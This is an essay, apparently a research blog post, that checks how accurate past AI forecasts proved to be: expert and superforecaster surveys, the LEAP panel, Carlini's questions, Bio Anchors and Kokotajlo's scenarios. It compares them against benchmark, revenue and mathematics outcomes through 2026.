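AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The organisers had hoped that the resolved questions would help settle this disagreement. They divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

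This result would be likely even if one side were right about the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. On 45 shorter-range indicators, the most and least worried participants largely agreed. If two people give the same forecast for 2024, they will score the same on it whatever happens that year. Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI, and someone's skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen probably reveals little about their judgement of AI risk. Luck also obscures any correlation when participants' scores are this close together.

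Karger and colleagues suggest that people may search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. This would help explain why neither side changed the other's views much in four months of debate. It would also make short-range accuracy a poor guide to long-range judgement, because the same person would be forecasting under different pressures.

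Reciprocal scoring was meant to fill that gap, and participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage over the experts in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The superforecasters then did worse than the experts on all four AI outcomes. Results on four related questions aren't enough to discredit the method, but they are a reason not to treat a high reciprocal score as a substitute for accuracy on AI.

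Most of the remaining short- and medium-range questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for a book on superintelligent machines, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does not, the two groups' Brier scores, where lower is better, would be close, at 0.0001 for superforecasters and 0.0081 for experts. If he does, both groups would score badly, at 0.98 and 0.83, even though the experts gave the event nine times the probability that superforecasters did.

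## Two open online surveys from late 2024

The tournament's remaining questions won't resolve for years, but the AI 2025 survey asked people to forecast only about a year ahead, so its answers can already be checked. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI. At about the same time, Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, invited readers to forecast AI in 2027 and 2030. Most of his questions are still open, but overconfidence in the answers can be detected before the outcomes are known.

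### Who forecast 2025

The AI 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks, and 421 people answered at least part of it (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

Most were fairly new to the field. In its review of the results, Epoch AI found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction, above 10%. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had given human-level AI an even chance by 2047. (The two definitions differ. AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, which should lead to earlier dates.)

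### How close the medians came

The table shows the figures respondents saw, the median forecast for the end of 2025, and the result. Respondents could also add an 80% range to each answer, and the last column shows the share of those ranges that contained the result.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
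| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
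| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The benchmark forecasts did well. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. Predicting no change would have been off by about 28 points, even from the best scores any lab or evaluator had obtained by late 2024. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants had not beaten a no-change forecast across all the resolved questions. The errors went in both directions, since progress was slower than expected on SWE-bench Verified and faster on Cybench and OSWorld.

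The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had already answered was below 24%, so o3 had passed it before 2025 began. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high, according to Epoch AI. Based on the leaderboard figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Combining a group that was much too low with a larger group that was slightly too high produced a median of 40%.

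Some of the error on Cybench came from an outdated starting figure. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from the correct figure, their median would have been 72%, halving the error. Some respondents also expected companies not to report high scores, because strong hacking abilities would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

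Many respondents assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified would soon approach the maximum, as scores usually do once models start to make progress on a benchmark. The median forecast was 88%, slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model tested by Epoch AI could solve.

The RE-Bench result is approximate because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models released in late 2025 might have scored higher.

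### Counting the ranges

Unlike AI Impacts' published forecasts, these ranges come from individual people, so we can measure how often a typical respondent's range contained the outcome. Converting the percentages back into counts gives 557 hits among the 684 benchmark ranges, or 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. The count is 145 of 222 (65%) for revenue and public concern together, and 702 of 906 (77%) across all seven questions.

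Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and the coverage figure may still be based on the lower number. The correction makes little difference to overall coverage on the benchmarks, which would still be about 79% if only 70% of the OSWorld ranges contained the corrected result.

Nobody seems to have published an aggregate range, but the figures let us test one that runs from the median of everyone's lower limits to the median of everyone's upper limits. If more than half of the individual ranges contain a result, then more than half of the lower limits are at or below it and more than half of the upper limits are at or above it, so the aggregate range contains it too. More than half of the individual ranges contained the result on every question, so the aggregate 80% range contained all seven results (almost certainly including the corrected one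 for OSWorld).

The central forecast for revenue, $16 billion, was the worst of the seven in dollar terms. Actual revenue was nearly twice as high but still fell inside the aggregate range. Individual respondents did worse than the aggregate, because 42% of their revenue ranges missed the actual figure when only 20% should have.

Seven hits out of seven is a good result but not a remarkable one. Seven independent, well-calibrated 80% ranges would all contain the outcome about 21% of the time. These questions weren't independent, since the same few models determined most of the benchmark scores, and the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes.

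Only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may be more careful than the rest. Epoch AI doesn't report average range widths, so we can't calculate interval scores. It does describe the OSWorld forecasts as quite uncertain, which may partly explain why so many of those ranges contained the actual result.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The revenue question's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also outdated, because it included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The three companies' real total at the end of that year was probably about $6.4 billion. The median forecast amounted to growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the corrected start and removed some 40% of the error in dollars. The rest of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

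Misreading the question probably explains less. The question asked for annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve, which for a fast-growing company is much more than the year's total. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year's revenue. Anyone who just multiplied the starting figure would have made the same forecast under either reading.

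Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved yes. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

That score depends heavily on the weapons question. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected at the time to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. Without that question, the score would be 0.14, so one judgement about a discontinued rating system determines whether these forecasts look useful or worthless.

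Respondents forecast three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. Many seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, and a few expected job losses to push the figure above 5%.

### What a group with short timelines can show

Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it by 2030. Their average score was 0.059, compared with −0.014 for the earlier group (higher is better), on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI Futures Project notes that its results would "naively" suggest human-level AI is on track for 2030. But although people who expect it soon were right about benchmarks, the results don't show which group has the better date.

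People who predict the same benchmark scores can also disagree about what those scores mean. Someone may expect AI to get nearly every test question right within two years and still think it will take decades to replace human workers, because real jobs are messier than tests.

The results also don't show that AI researchers in general would have done well. Respondents chose to take part, and most of them heard about the survey from people who already took fast progress seriously. A group inclined to give high numbers will look skilled in a year of fast progress like 2025. Revenue is the exception, because the group's forecasts were too low by nearly a factor of two. If people this optimistic about AI guessed too low, most others would probably have guessed even lower.

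One year's errors are also a poor guide to the next year's. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. In January 2026 she forecast the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would report by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the best AI completes about half the time. It was then just under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 60% range from 15 to about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). By early March the forecast already looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through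 2026* (2026).

Cotra's revenue forecast for December 2026 has a median of $110 billion and a 60% range of $60 billion to $300 billion. The top of the range is five times the bottom, which is a sensible width given that revenue had just grown nearly fivefold in a year.

### Carlini's test

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that people make confident claims about AI that nothing could refute, such as that it "can never reason". In response, Carlini posed about 30 questions with definite answers. For half of them, readers gave the probability of an event, and for the other half, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Readers could sign up for a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

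In a follow-up published by March 2025, Carlini pointed out that some of the ranges had to be wrong whatever happened, because no outcome can fall inside two ranges that don't overlap. When many people's ranges for the same question don't overlap, most of them must miss. Carlini gave an example in which at most half could be right.

Suppose 100 people forecast how many times something will happen by 2030. Fifty answer "0 to 5" and fifty answer "10 to 40", all at 90% confidence. An actual count of 3 would fall only in the lower range, 20 only in the higher range, and 7 in neither. At most 50 of the 100 forecasts can be right, although 90% confidence implies that about 90 should be.

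Real answers overlap less neatly, but the largest share of people who can be right is still easy to calculate. As we move up the scale from the lowest value, we add one to a running count wherever a range begins and subtract one just after a range ends. The largest share is the highest count divided by the number of people.

A single question like this doesn't convict the whole group, because well-calibrated people sometimes disagree sharply. The limit comes from their average over many questions. If a share $q$ of the questions split people in half like this, and every range held on all the others, total coverage would be

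$$
0.5q+(1-q)=1-0.5q .
$$

This is at least 90% only if $q$ is 20% or less. So if more than one question in five looks like the example, the group as a whole is overconfident, and we can know that years before any of the answers are known.

A similar calculation works for the yes-or-no questions. If half of the group gives an event a 95% chance and the other half gives it 5%, the average Brier score (lower is better) is (0.05² + 0.95²)/2, or about 0.45, whether or not the event happens. Each person expects a score of about 0.05, and could guarantee 0.25 by answering 50%.

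Carlini's test can't identify which people are overconfident, and some of the disagreement may come from people interpreting a question differently. The test finds overconfidence only where people disagree, so it can't detect an error that everyone shares, and passing it is no evidence that the ranges are good. The forecasters in the Hypermind contest could all have given nearly identical ranges for the 2022 MATH score, passed this test, and still missed the result by 30 points.

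Carlini's own view was much less confident than many readers' answers. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that within three to five years language models might surpass human experts at most economically useful mental work, or might only become cheaper and somewhat better. Carlini expected something in between. Carlini had good reason for caution, having dismissed language models as toys until about 2021. But very few outcomes could prove a forecast wrong when its range runs from modest improvement to better-than-expert AI.

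The earliest of the survey's target dates is in 2027, so nobody can fully score the ranges yet, but some may have failed already. One question was about the number of conjectures proved by AI, and many respondents thought it would probably be zero. By mid-2026, Planned Obsolescence described AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. The count of proved conjectures can't go down, so any range with an upper end of zero will miss if even one of these results meets the question's conditions.

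## The expert panel that has forecast AI since 2025

Both surveys from late 2024 collected one set of answers from whoever chose to reply. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, launched a panel of forecasters, most of whom it chose itself, and began questioning them about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel (LEAP) works and reports its first three rounds. The panel's forecasts do not appear to have been fully scored yet, but several have reached their deadlines or have already proved wrong.

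### How the panel states its uncertainty

Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of those rounds, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each set of five or six questions.

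Some groups the institute invited were more likely to answer than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. For staff of the leading AI labs, the share fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and found that it made little difference. But weighting can't add information that panelists leave out of their forecasts. Several skip questions on which they have inside information, and they are the people most likely to know what an unreleased model can do.

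For most quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The outer two form a 50% range, which should contain half of the outcomes, with a quarter below it and a quarter above. A single miss is therefore almost no evidence of poor calibration. With ranges this narrow, the direction of the misses is more informative than their number. If the ranges were well calibrated, five independent outcomes would all fall outside them about 3% of the time, but would all fall above them only about one time in a thousand.

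The institute scores each percentile separately. At the 75th, an outcome one point above the forecast costs 0.75 and an outcome one point below it costs 0.25. At the 25th, the two costs swap. Added together, the losses at the 25th and 75th come to a quarter of the interval score for the same range. (Outside a 50% range, each unit of distance adds 4 to the interval score.)

Like AI Impacts, the institute fits a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and averages the curves into a pooled distribution. Across all such questions, 49% of the pooled variance came from people's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The tails of these curves depend on the shape the institute assumed, because people gave no numbers beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues cite work showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one.

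One question can thus have three ranges. For example, experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of their central guesses ran from 9% to 30%, which shows only how much they disagreed. The aggregate forecast uses the medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles, which were 9% and 28%. The quartiles of the pooled distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%.

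### FrontierMath

The panel's first question was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that was also in the AI 2025 survey. In the summer of 2025, the institute told panelists that the best score so far was 19%. The ranges in the table run from the median 25th-percentile forecast to the median 75th-percentile forecast.

| Best score by the end of | Experts' median | Experts' 50% range | Public's 50% range | Outcome |
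|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 20% to 35% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 28% to 50% | At least 94% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 36% to 65% | At least 94% |

The 2025 figure, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, is just inside the experts' aggregate range, whose exact upper end was 41.3%. Three-quarters of the experts had central guesses of 37.5% or less, which was too low, but their stated uncertainty was wide enough for the aggregate range to include the outcome. On the interval score, where lower is better, the experts get 18 and the public about 38.

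The volunteers in the AI 2025 survey had done better half a year earlier, with a median of 40%. Most of them answered after OpenAI announced o3's result, whereas the institute gave its panel the best score Epoch AI had reported, which was lower. That low starting figure probably lowered the panel's forecasts, as with hacking tasks and revenue in the earlier survey.

The record score then rose to 94% by September 2026, Todd reports. Since a record can't fall, the experts' range for 2027 has already missed by at least 24 points, more than a year before the forecast's date. Fitting a beta curve, the shape the institute uses for percentages, to the experts' three figures for 2027 gives about a 1% chance of a score of 94% or more. The pooled distribution would have given a higher chance, since it also reflects disagreement among the experts.

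The miss for 2030 is only one point so far, and an outcome just above a 50% range is nothing unusual. The surprise is that AI got there more than four years early. (The panel's question is about the problems as they stood in April 2025, so the official figure may differ by a few points. That could undo the 2030 miss for now, but not the 2027 one.)

Experts with high forecasts pointed out that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024. One concluded that a FrontierMath score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028. Experts with low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was already over, that good training data were scarce, and that AI companies might lose interest in the benchmark.

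### Coding, long tasks, revenue and work

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, within weeks of the survey closing. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

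The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that the best AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The institute had told the forecasters that the current figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

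These medians may still turn out to be close, but only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year. In an earlier round, one panelist read METR's results as fourfold to tenfold growth a year, which Murphy and colleagues consider about right. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in early May to about seven and a half by the end of December and pass eight hours in January 2027. The median expert expected it to pass eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

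The superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. This error is much smaller than the one in the AI 2025 forecasts, which put revenue at just over half its actual level, though the gap will have grown by December if sales kept rising.

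Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the outcome was 5.7%. The institute had told panelists that the share in 2024 was 2%, but a later version of the same research raised that estimate to 4.1%. Panelists had therefore forecast a rise of 2 percentage points, while the actual rise from the corrected figure was 1.6. If the three figures are comparable, people took up AI at work slightly more slowly than the panel expected, and the forecast was too low only because the original 2024 estimate was too low.

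Nearly all these outcomes were above the median forecast, and the time horizon probably will be too. But they aren't a random sample. People had already underestimated benchmarks and revenue in 2022 and 2025. The panel's other forecasts for 2026, about data-centre capacity, junior hiring and the value of AI companies per employee, may turn out differently.

Panelists seem to have noticed the faster progress. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to the Industrial Revolution. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The institute will never score this question because it considers the answer inherently subjective.

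### One panelist's own ranges

Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, has scored five of his own forecasts. Three outcomes were inside his ranges. He missed on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro because he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Three hits out of five is about what we should expect if these were the 50% ranges that the panel normally asks for. The two misses are certain, but two of the hits are provisional. Of the three hits, only the forecast on AI-assisted work had reached its target date when Todd published the scores in October 2026. The other two were forecasts for the end of 2026. One was for a time horizon of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and the other was for revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies. Todd thinks the revenue forecast may turn out too high, though still within his range.

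Todd's FrontierMath error may be smaller than he suggests. He says he forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but the panel asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. He also calls himself more bullish than most, which would make no sense if he expected 32% a year later than the median expert expected 31%. The dates he gives imply that he was more than 60 points too low, but he was probably forecasting the score for 1 January 2026. If so, he was about 9 points too low.

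On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the experts' 14%. By his account, the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He gives two reasons why his forecasts, especially the earlier ones, underestimated progress. First, AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, but he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although under exponential growth it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

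Todd was right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Most other forecasters also expected this, so it does little to distinguish him from them, but it shows that forecasters didn't underestimate everything.

### Ten per cent by 2027

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts on the panel forecast between 18 August and 15 September 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in 2038, much earlier than the forecast of researchers surveyed in December 2024, which reached 50% in 2054.

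Experts disagreed widely about 2027, with a quarter of them giving 3% or less and another quarter giving 20% or more. Many of the optimists relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would have the result within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Optimists also cited the Olympiad results and argued that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked.

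The pessimists replied that known techniques can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. Only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved in 25 years. One mathematician on the panel thought that current AI could apply known methods but lacked the deep creativity these problems need, and another panelist thought there was little money in solving them. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

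In September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge followed in November. Hassabis's estimate was about two months too early, although a rival company succeeded first. The pessimists' mathematical arguments failed, but the argument some of them made about the prize's rules may still hold.

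Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on the panel, saw that the two-year wait nearly ruled out a yes by 2027, since somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he puts the chance of a yes at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

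If the panel's question depends on the award, the 2026 solutions can't count before late 2028. They might not count by 2030 either. The Clay Institute took seven years after the one earlier solution was published to announce that it met the conditions, and a similar delay now would last until 2033.

But the panel's written criteria don't mention the award. They require "credible reports by CMI [the Clay Institute] that a solution has been found". The solution must also come from AI or from people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If AI only helped, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that its part was original, important and probably indispensable. The question could therefore fairly resolve to yes if the Clay Institute endorsed one of the proofs in 2027 but paid the money later.

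| Brier score for the 2027 question (lower is better) | Median expert, 10% | Mayland, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves yes | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Resolves no | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Neither result would be much evidence of how well these people foresaw progress in mathematics. Mayland was mainly forecasting what the Clay Institute would do by 2027. The median expert's 10% is hard to explain on the strict reading, which suggests that many experts either overlooked the waiting period or were forecasting when AI would find a solution.

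If they were forecasting the solution, a single event that they gave a 10% chance can't prove the forecast wrong, but it is evidence against it. Someone who had given 50% would have rated the outcome five times as likely, so a reader who initially trusted both forecasters equally should now favour the second by five to one. The early date strengthens the case a little. If we spread the 10% evenly over the months from the survey to the end of 2027, the chance of a solution by September 2026 was between 4% and 5%.

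The second solution adds less evidence than it seems to, because both solutions came from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability. That improvement also explains the FrontierMath score and the earlier surprises on Metaculus and in the AI Impacts surveys.

### What the "23% chance of rapid progress" measures

Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can outperform the best people in most fields. Superforecasters gave 14% and the public 26%. (By coincidence, 23% is also the share of experts whose central forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was at least 90%.)

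The objection to this figure is that the experts were forecasting a vote. They estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so sees no chance of the rapid scenario, might still answer 23% because they expect 23% of their colleagues to choose "rapid". Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for "rapid".

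The two meanings coincide only if panelists expect the vote to be almost unanimous, which seems unlikely given how much they already disagree about the future. One panelist predicted that AI would match the rapid scenario in most areas but only the moderate one in robotics, and that people would remain divided about what it could do.

The paper's summary describes the 23% as the chance that the world will most closely resemble the rapid scenario, but a chart caption describes the figures as participants' estimates of the proportion of panelists who would choose each option. The experts' written explanations provide some support for the first description. One who expected rapid progress gave a 35% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030, and another called 2030 the median date for it, so at least some people answered with a probability in mind. The 23% is probably a mixture of both kinds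 of estimate, and it shouldn't be treated as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

A vote at least gives a definite answer to a question about "the general level of AI progress", which would otherwise have none. In spring 2026 the institute used a vote more clearly. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so an answer could only be a probability.

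Experts had also expected 28% for the slow scenario, and part of its description is already out of date. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" and people still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The slow scenario could still win the vote if robots and self-driving cars disappoint, because panelists must choose the description that fits best overall.

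## Bio Anchors, What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

Three of the best-known AI forecasts each came from a single model or story, unlike surveys and panels, which combine many people's views. In her 2020 Bio Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra calculated a wide range of dates for human-level AI from a handful of inputs. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, described the next five years as one sequence of events in *What 2026 Looks Like*. In April 2025 he and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, including Lifland, did the same for the period through 2027 in *AI 2027*.

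### One number that moved every date

Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI and how fast "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing because they get the same result with less computing. Human-level AI becomes possible when effective compute reaches the required amount.

Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a human-level AI from several comparisons with biology, including the human brain and all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a model comparable to a brain would have about 10¹⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Training it would take about H × 10³⁰ operations, where H is the "horizon", the time in seconds before the model learns how well it has done.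 Nobody knew what horizon a human-level AI would need, so her estimates of the computation covered many orders of magnitude, and her forecast dates were spread widely around the 2050s.

Cotra stated much less uncertainty about the growth rate, but her estimate turned out to be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she left out the lengthening of training runs. She also expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. On a logarithmic scale, the error on algorithms explains about three-quarters of the shortfall.

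Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Older evidence from six other fields suggested 13 to 36 months. Tripling efficiency each year means halving the computing needed every seven and a half months, which is faster than any of that evidence suggested. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains that researchers had already found most of the savings in the easy task of matching an old system, while the most advanced models left much more room for improvement.

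A simplified version of the model shows why the wide spread of dates gave little protection. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$
T=\frac{\log\left(H\times 10^{30}/10^{23}\right)}{\log g}.
$$

| Horizon | Operations needed | Date if growth is 3.6 times a year | Date if growth is 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
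| One second | 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2027 |
| One hour | 4 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| One year | 3 × 10³⁷ | 2046 | 2034 |

(Cotra's own dates were later, partly because she also gave weight to comparisons that demand more computing.)

The lower growth rate gives a wide range, 2033 to 2046, but the correct rate puts the middle case in 2030, before the range begins. All of the width came from the horizon, because the growth rate was a single number. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticized the real report for this about two years after it came out, saying the model was probably overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing.

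The effect on the full model was similar. Alexander says Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast from early 2026. In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say that the forecast range of dates was wrong. But the inputs to the forecast could be checked every year, and one of them proved wrong long before the dates could be tested.

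A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that Cotra's forecast would have been more accurate if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress. The commenter suggests that social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replies that she had little choice of figure, since only one suitable study of algorithms existed at the time. But the commenter points out that Cotra listed about five changes when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. This shows that reasonable people could have got quite different dates from the same model, though it doesn't prove that social pressure affected the first result.

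A model's range also leaves out the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Bio Anchors that somebody would discover a new approach to AI before the 2050s, a discovery that no estimate of computing could account for. Alexander thinks nobody has, and that AI arrived ahead of schedule because the existing approach improved faster than expected.

### A single path through 2026

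Kokotajlo's 2021 story gave no ranges. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical claims mostly came true, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

"What 2026 Looks Like", published more than a year before ChatGPT, described text predictors becoming chatbots, then writing notes to themselves as they reasoned, then working as agents and teams of agents. In the story, AI companies earned enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and the largest training run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nardo counts all of this as right. But the story also included a surge of AI propaganda, AI shifting people's political views, personalised feeds and censorship sorting people into bubbles, and an internet split into ideological blocs, one perhaps run by a Christian coalition. Kokotajlo has since said that there was less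 propaganda than he feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

Nardo attributes this to technical forecasters being able to extend straight lines on logarithmic graphs, which politics doesn't offer. That seems right, although the division isn't entirely clean. One correct prediction, that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would control what they say, is at least as much about culture as technology. Another, "2026 is the age of the AI assistant", could hardly have failed once chatbots existed. Some technical predictions also had the wrong date. In the story, AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

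Some misses were to be expected, because a story that makes nine independent claims, each 80% likely, has only about a 13% chance of getting them all right. The misses don't show that Kokotajlo was a poor forecaster, but his readers couldn't tell which claims were doubtful. Someone preparing in 2021 for 2026 would have needed a second story with similar technology but different politics.

### How fast reality moved along AI 2027

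AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI speeds up the company's research by 50% in early 2026, beats the best human coders by March 2027 and surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but that a concrete hypothesis can be useful even if it is unlikely.

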